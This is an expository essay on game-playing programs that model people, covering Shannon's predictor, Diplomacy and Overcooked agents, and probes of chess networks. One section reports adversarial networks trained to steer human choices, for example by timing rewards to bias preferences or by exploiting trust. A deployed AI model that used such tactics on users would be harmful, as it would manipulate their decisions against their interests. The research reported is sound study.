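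The model assumes that a person reasons through some number of steps. At level 0, the person expects the program to repeat its last choice. At level 1, the person expects the program to reason at level 0, and the person chooses the best reply to that, and so on. The person may change levels after each result and may make mistakes. After every play, the program uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the person's level and for how the person changes levels.

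Like Shannon's machine, the program can record only whether a person repeats or changes a choice, not the level of reasoning behind it. In a game with two choices, the levels repeat in a cycle of four, and after any given result, two of the four predict a repeat and two predict a change. After a win, for example, levels 0 and 3 both predict a repeat, so a repeat alone cannot distinguish them. The program can combine evidence from many earlier plays, but its success is still only weak evidence that people reason in levels. It is good evidence that their choices have a pattern over time.

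### Training an adversary on a network that imitates people

The programs described so far predict a person's next choice from habits the person has already shown. A stronger program could arrange events so that those habits lead the person toward a chosen outcome. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, took a step toward such a program by training a recurrent neural network to predict people's next choices in a task with two options. A recurrent network has an internal state, a short list of numbers that it updates after each event.

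Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, then used such networks to train programs that influence people. They followed the same three steps in each of their experiments:

1. They fitted a recurrent network, the learner model, to the choices of people doing an ordinary version of the task. Its state $x_t$ depends on the previous state, the person's last action and reward, and what the person now sees. From this state it computes a probability $\pi_t(a)$ for each possible action $a$. Training minimises $-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t)$, summed over all the people, where $a_t$ is the action each person actually took.
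2. They froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled the rewards or the events in the task and earned points when the learner model did what the researchers had chosen as the goal.
3. They tested the adversary on new people recruited online. In two of the tasks, the learner model followed each person's actual choices, and the adversary used its state to decide what to do next.

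This resembles the training of the Leela odds networks against a fixed imitation of human players. Training directly on people would have taken far too many games. The table lists the number of people and the main result for each task.

| Task and goal | People used to fit the model | New people tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two options: make people prefer one | 484 | 157 | They chose it 70% of the time |
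| Go/no-go: cause mistakes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game: earn the most | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a random player |
| Trust game: equalise earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap was smaller than with a random player |

All four differences were statistically significant ($P<0.001$).

**Choosing between two options.** People repeatedly chose the left or right square on a screen and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to place 25 rewards on each square over the whole task, but people still chose the target square 70% of the time.

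The adversary achieved this mainly through timing. In simulations, it began by rewarding the target square repeatedly. Once the learner model had settled on that square, the adversary placed rewards on the other one, where the learner model didn't see them. It rewarded the target less often to save rewards for later. If the learner model tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back. The learner model also tended to alternate, so when it had just tried the other square without success and was likely to leave it, the adversary put a reward there.

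In each of the go/no-go task's 350 trials, people saw either a "go" signal, for which they had to press the space bar, or a "no-go" signal, for which they had to hold back. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, since 90% of them had to be go. It placed more of the no-go signals towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but still spread them out so that people wouldn't be ready for them.

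The increase was 2.2 mistakes per person, or 23%. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 or more mistakes in both conditions, so the figures describe reasonably attentive people. This adversary received no information about the person it was facing, so it could exploit only a tendency of people in general.

In the trust game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the total. To earn the most, the adversary had to return enough to encourage further investment while still keeping a profit. It started with generous repayments, especially to people who invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

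The other version of the adversary aimed for equal earnings. If a person sent 10 units, for example, it returned about 30% of the tripled amount, leaving each side with around 20. It also repaid small investments generously at first, because a person who sends almost nothing stays far ahead whatever the adversary returns.

The trust results show that the same method can serve opposite goals, but the selfish adversary was compared with a player that repays at random, which is easy to beat because it gives back half the money on average. A simple rule, such as always returning a quarter until the last round, would have better tested how much the adversary gained from its model of people.

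In the two-option experiment, the adversary reached 76.4% against the learner model, compared with 70% against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the two samples may have differed. They also point out that an adversary can push the learner model into situations that were rare in its training data, where its predictions may be poor. They kept the networks small, at 3 to 10 internal units, partly for this reason (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

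*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up by George, Iyer and colleagues, fitted even smaller networks, with four internal units, to people's choices in the two-option and go/no-go tasks. It examined the networks' fixed points, which are the states a network settles into if the same event keeps happening. In the two-option task, the adversary significantly changed only the fixed points for unrewarded choices. One of them moved from −0.24 to +1.11, from a slight lean one way to a clear lean the other. This fits the original experiment, where the adversary's main tactic was to control when people went without a reward.

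### Sequence predictors or models of minds

Shannon put a question mark after "Mind-Reading" in his title, and his machine's win over SEER, a relay machine, supports his caution. His machine won with the same rule it used against people. It could exploit any opponent, with or without a mind, whose next choice depended on recent plays.

In the learner models, the fixed weights hold what is common to the people in the training data, and the changing state summarises what one person has done so far. Shannon's machine has only a record of its current opponent, which starts empty in every match. The odds networks in chess don't track individual opponents, so they have only the general patterns in their weights.

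Dezfouli and colleagues also tested whether an adversary trained for one kind of learner would work on another. They used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. An adversary trained against Q-learning got it to choose the target 73.4% of the time.

| Opponent | Adversary trained on human choices | Adversary trained on Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
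| Model of human choices | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| Q-learning | 55.2% | 73.4% |

So the adversary had learned something specific to how people respond to rewards in this task, rather than a general way to influence any learner. But the second adversary was just as specific to Q-learning, and nobody would say that it had a model of a mind.

The better argument for calling the learner model psychological is that it had to predict how people would react to changes. It was trained on people's choices under ordinary reward schedules, yet its predictions were still good enough to guide the adversary when the schedule was deliberately misleading. A program that only continued familiar sequences could easily have failed under those conditions. On this evidence, the learner model represents a small part of human psychology, namely how people's preferences shift after rewards and disappointments.

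The researchers fitted a separate network for each task, and the one for the trust game had three internal units. Each network may have learned only the patterns in its own task. A fuller model of people should be able to use what it learned in one task to predict choices in another. The experiments didn't test whether, for example, learning about disappointment from the two squares helped a network predict how much someone would invest after a poor repayment.

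## Games in which equilibrium play gives no guarantee

In the trust game, unlike chess and two-player poker, both players can gain from the same choice. In games like that, and in many games with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a good result. A program can play its part in one equilibrium perfectly and still do badly because the other players are following a different one.

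### Why the guarantee fails

Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor. Each scores 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide and score 0. There are two obvious equilibria, one for each side. A program that trains with copies of itself will settle on one of them, say keeping right, and score 1 every time. Among people who keep left 90% of the time, it averages 0.1, whereas keeping left would average 0.9. The highest average the program can guarantee is 0.5, by choosing a side at random.

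This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a strategy from any of its equilibria secures the value of the game.

With a third player, the guarantee fails even if winnings and losses always cancel out. In the simple majority game, each of three players secretly names one of the others. If two players name each other, they win half a point each and the third loses a point. Each of the three possible pairings is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing their choice alone. But if B and C pair up, A loses a point every round whomever A names, so no strategy can guarantee A more than −1, the worst possible result.

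A program that expects perfect play can benefit from an opponent's mistakes in a zero-sum game, but a partner's mistakes can hurt it when the players share a goal. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare two tiny games. In the zero-sum game, the program picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person replies badly. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that is worth 8 points to both sides if the person replies correctly, but it gets 1, the worst possible score, if the person replies badly.

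### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders at the same time. A unit can support the move of another unit, even another player's, but the support works only if it exactly matches the order for that move. A player who controls 18 centres wins. If the game is drawn, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

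Diplomacy is zero-sum because the total score is fixed, but players can hardly make progress without temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program named DORA by self-play, without any human games. On each turn, DORA considers a small set of promising actions for every player, computes an approximate equilibrium among them and plays its own part of that equilibrium. They first tested it in a two-player version, France against Austria. Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA still won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the much harder side. Its overall score, corrected for luck, was 78%.

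Like KataGo, DORA beat strong people while remaining far from equilibrium. A program trained solely to beat it won about 90% of their games.

The researchers then trained DORA for the seven-player game. They tested it and other programs by having one copy of a program play against six copies of another. The other programs included SearchBot, which was built earlier from human games.

| Single program | Its six opponents | Score of the single program |
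| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | The first DORA | 3.2% |
| A version that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same version | DORA | 3.2% |

Strength alone doesn't explain these results. If DORA scored 11% only because it was weaker than SearchBot, SearchBot should have done well among six DORAs, but it did terribly. The clearest evidence comes from two DORAs produced by the same method, differing only in their random starting point. If only strength mattered, at least one should have scored 14.3% or more against copies of the other, but neither did. Each had apparently learned conventions that the other didn't share.

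### Planning that stays close to human play

The version of DORA that started from human games did much better among human-like players, but continued self-play tends to pull a program away from human conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that limits this drift. The method builds on piKL, an algorithm that Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced earlier that year.

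The method starts with an imitation policy $\tau$, which a network learns from human games. It assumes that each player wants a high expected value but pays a penalty for departing from $\tau$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The policy with the best total gives action $a$ a probability

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

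where $Q(a)$ is the expected value of the action. A large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to human behaviour, and a small one lets it pursue the highest value. (In the softmax rule for cheap and costly mistakes, $\lambda$ worked the other way round, and a large value meant better play.)

Suppose a player can hold a position, support a neighbour or make a surprise attack. People usually hold, although the attack is worth the most.

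| Action | Imitation policy | Expected value | Policy at $\lambda=0.1$ | Policy at $\lambda=0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 70% | 0.20 | 56% | 0.1% |
| Support | 25% | 0.25 | 33% | 3% |
| Attack | 5% | 0.30 | 11% | 97% |

At $\lambda=0.1$, the predicted play still resembles that of a typical person who has thought a little harder, but at $\lambda=0.01$ the player nearly always attacks. An action that people almost never play stays unlikely unless its advantage is large compared with $\lambda$.

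The value of an action depends on what the other six players do, so the program has to work out all seven policies together:

1. It samples up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. It estimates the value of each action against the other players' current policies.
3. It recalculates every player's policy with the formula and averages the result with earlier rounds.
4. It repeats this many times, then chooses its own action.

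Bakhtin and colleagues' program, Diplodocus, predicts the other players' actions using a range of values of $\lambda$, because some people play more carefully than others. It chooses its own action with a very small $\lambda$, usually 0.0001, so it plays close to a best response to the roughly human behaviour it predicts. The same planning runs during self-play, so the value network learns how positions turn out when the players are strong but still play in a recognisably human way.

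A simpler approach is to train a best response to the imitation policy alone, much as the chess developers trained Leela against Maia. The researchers built such a program, BRBot, for comparison. But the imitation policy makes some blunders that real people would avoid, and a best response learns to rely on them. In piKL, a serious blunder has a low $Q$, so the formula gives it a lower probability than the imitation policy does.

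### Diplodocus against people

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Six people and one program played in each game, and nobody knew which player was the program. The ranks below are by Elo rating and cover the 43 players, programs included, with at least five games.

| Program | Games | Average score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
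| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

(Diplodocus-High trained with larger values of $\lambda$, so it stayed closer to human play.)

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. Diplodocus was clearly better than an average participant and very probably better than DORA, but the tournament can't show that it was better than BRBot or the best people. BRBot's good result suggests that even a best response to a flawed imitation of people works far better in this game than self-play alone.

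DORA's 13% is close to an even share, a modest result for a method that had beaten top players in the two-player game. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. One wrote that DORA "has a habit of annoying many players and doing badly as a result". Another said that it didn't allow for vindictiveness, and described a game in which DORA, as Turkey, kept playing as if Russia would not attack.

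All three experts picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but disagreed about which one. The expert who preferred Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while another called it exceptional. Even experts can find it hard to judge a Diplomacy player from seven games.

### Predicting moves from conversation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, which combines planning with a language model.

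Cicero's main addition to the planning is an imitation policy that depends on the conversation as well as the board. Diplodocus predicts what people tend to do in a given position with a given recent history. If half of them would retreat and half would attack, it can't predict better than 50–50 from the position and history. Cicero can also use what the player has just written.

In one example, Cicero is playing France and proposes ending its fight with England. Its next move depends on England's reply, although the board is the same either way. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will leave the English Channel, and it withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place.

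Players often lie. During play, Cicero uses the piKL formula, rather than a separate lie detector, to discount promises that a player would gain by breaking. If the imitation policy gives a 10% chance of an attack after a promise to retreat, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to that player than retreating, piKL with $\lambda=0.1$ raises the predicted chance to 23%. Cicero also accounts for which messages each player has seen, since a player about to be attacked hasn't seen those between the attackers.

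Cicero also uses the predictions to write its messages. Before each message, it picks an "intent", a set of planned moves for itself and the recipient. Its own part is the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient, it considers only moves that the person is fairly likely to play and picks the one that helps Cicero most. The language model then writes a message that fits the intent. To train this model, the researchers labeled millions of messages from human games with the moves they implied, using a second network that predicts both players' moves from their conversation. They trained that network only on cases where the players seemed to be telling the truth. Cicero also estimates how a message would change the other players' moves, and drops the message if the change would hurt its own prospects.

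Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and averaged a score of 25.8%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and its opponents weren't told it was a program. The paper compares its score with the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, but that figure follows from Cicero's own, because the six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2%. A fairer comparison is an even split among seven players, or 14.3%, and Cicero scored almost twice that.

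The result doesn't show how much of Cicero's score came from understanding the messages. The score is about the same as Diplodocus's in games without messages, but the opponents and the game were different, and a program that ignored every message would probably have had trouble finding allies. Cicero also considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not model how a broken promise might affect a relationship later in the game.

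### Cooperation in a shared kitchen

Unlike Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation with competition, the video game Overcooked is purely cooperative. Carroll and colleagues turned it into a simplified test in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it, and both get the same reward. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

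The researchers trained some programs by self-play or in small populations of programs. They trained another with a human model, a network that learned to imitate people from about eight recorded games in each kitchen. They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of program in five kitchens. The program trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of its rivals in the other two. Its advantage across all five kitchens was statistically significant.

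The evidence is weaker than it first looks. The researchers left out 41 games, many because people just watched the program or deliberately got in its way. When the uncooperative games are included, the advantage over self-play narrowly misses significance ($p=0.06$). People also adapted to the self-play programs by learning to step aside, which a fixed imitation of a person can't do.

Still, the self-play programs failed in ways that resemble the corridor example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would walk in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people who went the other way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. The program trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted its route to the person.

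Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only by exposing the program to more situations, since it behaved less predictably than a self-play partner. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single program on many different kitchens.

### Doing well with people without human data

Later results support that explanation more strongly than expected. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 programs separately by self-play and saved copies of each when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new program to work with all of these frozen copies, a method they named Fictitious Co-Play. The separately trained programs follow different conventions, and the early copies are slow or incompetent partners.

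In games with 114 people, teams with the new program delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play program or one trained with a human model. People also preferred the new program as a partner, though only narrowly over the one trained with a human model ($p=0.047$). When the researchers removed the early versions and tested the program with an imitation of a person, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game. Playing with a half-trained program is apparently useful practice because its mistakes are similar enough to a person's.

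This counts against the view that a program needs human data to work well with people. It is weaker evidence on whether good human data would help, because the human model that the program beat was based on only about five recorded games per kitchen, split between training and testing. A little human data also influenced the program's design, because the researchers chose the number of partners by testing with an imitation of human play.

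Researchers have since tried other ways to vary the partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its program scored higher with people than an expert human partner did ($p=0.045$). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used a range of suboptimal partners and reports good coordination with 40 people.

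Jha and colleagues also ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, and found that self-play across many kitchens can produce a program that works well with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a population of partners across randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new program to work with that population, again in varied kitchens. The program also had to predict what would happen next, which requires predicting its partner's moves to some extent.

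They tested six methods with 73 people in two kitchens. Their program scored highest, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained in both. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. But none of the six methods trained on human data, so we can't tell from the study whether a good model of people would have done better.

Training in many different kitchens doesn't by itself solve the problem of conventions. In a simpler task, where two players had to meet at one of two goals, a program trained by self-play across many layouts did well on new layouts, but when its partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' program.

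In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra writes programs that play a later version of Overcooked and the cooperative card games Hanabi and Yokai. This approach still depends on human data, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. One of the Hanabi programs also uses a published set of conventions for giving hints.

Training with varied partners probably works in Overcooked because the game has few conventions and a partner's choice is soon visible. A program trained with partners who move clockwise and partners who move anticlockwise can watch a new partner for a second and move the same way. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population of training partners. Thirty-two partners could cover every combination of five two-way conventions, but twenty such conventions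 have over a million combinations. A program that learns well wouldn't need to train on every combination, but it would need some experience of each convention. In the full game of Diplomacy, those conventions include English, which the players use to negotiate.

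## Does training to beat people produce a model of human psychology?

A program that plays against people, or against imitations of them, learns something about how people behave. Whether that amounts to a model of human psychology depends on what the program represents. An engine with a contempt setting represents its opponent with a single number, while Cicero's predictions change with what a player has just written. The table lists four kinds of knowledge, from least to most detailed.

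| Knowledge | Example | Systems that have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strength number | The opponent is 400 points weaker | Contempt in Stockfish, Komodo and Leela; KataGo's handicap input |
| A move predictor | 30% of players will miss this reply | Maia, the Leela odds networks, search-contempt, Diplodocus, the opponent models in poker, SEER and Shannon's machine |
| Hidden traits | This player is tired, or reasons two steps ahead | The matching-pennies program that estimates levels of reasoning; the learner models that follow a person's changing preferences |
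| Beliefs, goals and emotions | This player expects an attack and still resents the last one | Cicero, to a small extent |

A hidden trait here means a property of the player that the program has to infer from behaviour. Maia-2 and Maia-3 take the player's rating as an input and Otter takes the clock, so they don't infer these properties. Cicero only partly qualifies for the last row because the goals it infers are moves planned for the current turn, and it doesn't model anything like a grudge.

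### When knowledge of the opponent pays

The argument that training against people should push a program towards psychology is short. A best response depends on what the opponent will do, so anything that improves the prediction can improve the result. Let $o$ be whatever the program observes about its opponent, and $u(a)$ the result of move $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid o]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

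The left side is the average result of a program that observes $o$ and then picks the best move, and the right side is the average result of a program that picks one move for everybody. The left side can't be smaller, because a program can ignore what it observes. The two sides are equal if the same move is best against every kind of opponent.

Suppose half of a program's opponents are tired and miss the refutation of a trap 70% of the time, while the other half are fresh and miss it 20% of the time. In a level position, the safe move is worth 0.5, and the trap is worth 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it fails. In a lost position, the safe move is worth 0.02, and the trap is worth 0.6 if it works and 0 if it fails.

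| Position | Safe move | Trap, tired opponent | Trap, fresh opponent | Best average without knowing who is tired | Best average with that knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Lost | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In the level position, a program that can recognise tired players sets the trap only for them and gains 0.08 a game. In the lost position it sets the trap for everyone, so recognising tired players gains nothing. In odds chess, a program playing without its queen benefits from knowing the mistakes people make in general, but knowing about its particular opponent helps only when different people fall for different traps.

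### What an odds network has no reason to learn

The Leela odds networks receive the board but nothing about the opponent's rating, clock or earlier games, so they can't use that information.

An opponent who began with an extra queen and is now only a rook ahead has made mistakes, which could be a sign that they are weak or tired and will make more. But the odds networks learned from games against imitators such as Maia 1900, which always plays at the same level. Its blunder on move 10 doesn't help predict how well it will play on move 20, except through the resulting position, whereas a person who blunders might keep playing badly for the next quarter of an hour. Training against a fixed imitator therefore removes the patterns that a model of tiredness would predict. Training against imitators of many ratings would restore one of those patterns, because past mistakes would then be evidence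 of the opponent's rating.

Even with richer inputs, a program may only need to predict moves to win, because a best response depends only on the probability of each reply. If one player grabs pawns out of greed and another because a coach recommended it, the program can set the same trap for both. The difference in motive matters only when it leads to different moves, for example if a painful loss makes the greedy player grab fewer pawns but doesn't change how the coached player plays.

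However, a network trained only to predict moves might still come to represent players' traits. It has to predict moves in an enormous number of positions, and storing "this player is weak" once may take less capacity than storing the effects of that weakness separately for each position. Researchers have looked inside networks to see whether this happens, and have partly answered the question.

### How much a result can teach

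A program that learns only from results also learns slowly. A chess game has three possible results, so one result carries at most $\log_2 3$ bits of information, or about 1.6. If a person makes 40 moves in the game and has 30 options each time, the moves carry up to

$$40\times\log_2 30\approx 196\text{ bits}$$

(Chess offers over 30 moves a turn on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024).)

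Both figures are upper limits. If Leela wins 45% of its queen-odds games, loses 45% and draws 10%, each result carries 1.4 bits. In Leela's ordinary self-play, with one decisive game for every twenty draws, a result carries only 0.3 bits. Human moves are also far from equally likely. If the six most popular moves in a typical position have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, each choice carries about 2 bits, or roughly 80 bits for the game. Much of that is inherently unpredictable noise.

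The gap is still large. Suppose a program sets a trap, and its developers want to know whether people miss the refutation 40% of the time or only 30%. Missing it raises the program's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. By counting people's replies, the developers could tell in about 170 games, by the usual statistical standards. Using only the results, they would need about 4,900 games, because they would have to distinguish a winning rate of 52% from one of 50%.

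Leela's developers avoid most of this problem because the odds network's policy learns from the imitator's moves as well as from results. But to learn anything those moves don't contain, such as what people do when tired, the network would need games against actual people. The results of the bots' first million games on Lichess contain at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes.

Training on game results may not even teach a program to use an opponent model that its designers have built in. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) gave a learning program a second network that predicted where its opponent was going. When both networks started from random settings, the early predictions were useless and the program learned to ignore them. It rarely went back to using them, even though they could have improved later, so the researchers had to train the predictor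 separately first.

### Games that reward more knowledge

Petran and Edelkamp tested when such a predictor helps. In their game, two players collect food on a small grid covered in fog, and each sees only the cells nearby. Against an unfamiliar opponent that was also collecting food, the predictor improved the program's result by 0.31 to 0.52 items. The benefit vanished in well-trained programs when the opponent could see everything and just followed the program around, because the opponent's goal was then obvious. It also vanished when food was plentiful. These opponents were simple programs, so the experiment concerns goals and not psychology, but it makes sense that inferring a person's goal would also help when the goal is hidden and knowing it would change one's own move.

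Less is hidden in chess than in poker or Diplomacy. Both players can see a threat on the board, whatever the player who made it was thinking. In poker, the same bet can come from a strong hand or from a frustrated player trying to win back a loss, and the right reply depends on which. Messages have a similar effect in Diplomacy, where a single one can change whether Cicero predicts that a fleet will leave or attack.

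A clock puts players under pressure, but it also shows how long they think about each move. The network Allie learns to predict a person's thinking time as well as their move. A program that observed thinking times could detect that someone had spent a minute on an obvious recapture, which the move alone would not reveal.

Knowing a player's small habits becomes more valuable over repeated games. If knowing one of Pablo Restrepo's habits gained 0.01 points a game, it would gain about 90 points over the 9,089 games he reported. But learning one player's habits can require many games. *Matilda* cites earlier work in which adapting Maia to one player raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but took at least 5,000 of that player's games. With around 1,000 games, the unadapted network was often better. A newer method that starts from similar players needs only about 20 games.

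A program may also benefit more from modelling a player whose choices it can influence. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this in a form of chess for teams of two, where one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece and the other, the "hand", chooses the move. The hand was a version of Maia. Only one of the brains led Maia to better moves than Maia would have chosen alone. The improvement was 0.3%, and the designers had explicitly programmed that brain to minimise Maia's expected losses. So playing alongside a weaker partner doesn't by itself make a program good at steering that partner.

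### What researchers have found inside networks

A linear probe tests whether a network contains a particular piece of information. The researcher records the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and trains a simple classifier to predict some quantity from a weighted sum of them. If the classifier works on new examples, the activations contain that quantity in an easily readable form.

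Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a language model trained on chess games represents player skill. He trained a small model to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games, without giving it the rules or the players' ratings. A probe on the trained model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.3% on a network of the same design with random weights, because even an untrained network passes on some of the information in the moves. Training therefore raised the probe's accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

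Karvonen also tested whether the model used this information. He took the average activations in games between strong players, subtracted those in games between weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations while it played. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, this raised the model's winning rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference lowered it to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the winning rate much more, from 16.7% to 43.2%, probably because without it the model played like the weak players who seemed to have made those moves.

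This is good evidence that a model trained to predict moves can learn to represent a hidden trait of the player, though the conditions were favourable. The model saw every earlier move of the game, its training data included players of many strengths, and skill affects almost every move.

Maia-3 has no need to infer skill, because it gets the rating $k$ directly. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, describes how the rating enters the network, as a mixture of two learned lists of 128 numbers:

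$$\mathbf{e}_k=\gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

Maia-3 represents a player rated 1500 as 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". The only information it receives about a player's ability is therefore a single point on a line, although that point affects its predictions in complicated ways.

Litman disabled each of the network's 128 attention heads, the parts that combine information from different squares, in turn at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most for a given move tended to lie deeper in the network. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 of a layer, in a network of eight layers. Litman notes that human players also plan further ahead as they improve. But the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three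 moves, so depth in the network doesn't seem to correspond to depth of planning.

*Playing Dumb* tests whether Maia-2 plays like a beginner because it fails to represent the relevant facts. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which changing only the rating input turned its predicted move from a blunder into the best move. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate, with little variation across rating settings. Retraining only the network's last layer raised its accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%, which shows that the earlier layers already contained the information needed for the best move.

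When Maia-2 imitates a beginner who overlooks a threat, its activations still represent the threat. This may partly reflect its design, since it extracts features from the board before the rating has any effect. Either way, the model seems closer to a record of which visible facts beginners fail to act on than to a simulation of how a beginner sees the board. Such a record is just as useful as a simulation for an engine designed to set traps.

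Maia can also reproduce human biases without being given a description of them. *Modeling the Centaur* compared its recommendations with Leela's and found that Maia favoured captures and checks, as people do. But Maia was no less likely than Leela to recommend moving pieces backwards, which human players tend to avoid. People's preference for captures and checks could come from how they direct their attention, but Maia can reproduce it by learning only how often people play those moves.

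A model can get better at predicting people's moves without learning more about people. *Matilda* gave another network Maia-3's predictions and Stockfish's evaluations of the same moves. For players rated above 3000 in blitz, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Adding a learned description of each player's style gained only another 0.2 points, so the main thing Maia-3 lacked for predicting these players was chess calculation.

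Researchers have often studied ordinary Leela networks this way too. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* found that one such network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play at once. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles in which the look-ahead finds the right move but other learned preferences override it. Information inside a network may therefore have no effect on the move it chooses.

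All of this evidence concerns chess knowledge or networks that imitate people. No published study appears to have probed an odds network, so we have no direct evidence about what training to beat human-like opponents adds.

The closest experiment uses Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a program with artificial partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The program had a memory and could assign its partner to either job. It received a reward for soup but none for predicting its partner.

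Probes could read the partner's speeds from the program's memory, and more accurately as an episode went on. They did less well on a program that had trained with only one partner, and worst on one that had met many partners but couldn't assign them jobs. When the researchers swapped a partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the program changed the partner's job. So it had learned a hidden trait from results alone, which is difficult but not impossible according to the information estimate. The trait was simple and directly affected the reward, and training ran for millions of time steps. An opponent's frustration is harder to detect and changes fewer decisions.

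### A test for the odds networks

Comparing an odds network with an ordinary Leela network would not be enough to show that the odds network models human psychology. Fine-tuning on odds games changes a network in many ways, and some of them, such as avoiding exchanges when behind, would help against any weaker opponent. Finding human concepts in the network would not be enough either, because researchers have found many of them in AlphaZero, which trained without human games.

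A better test would compare three networks:

1. The base network is a strong Leela network that has learned only from self-play.
2. The human-tuned network starts from the base and trains at queen odds against human-imitation networks.
3. The engine-tuned network starts from the same base and trains on the same number of odds games against weakened engines.

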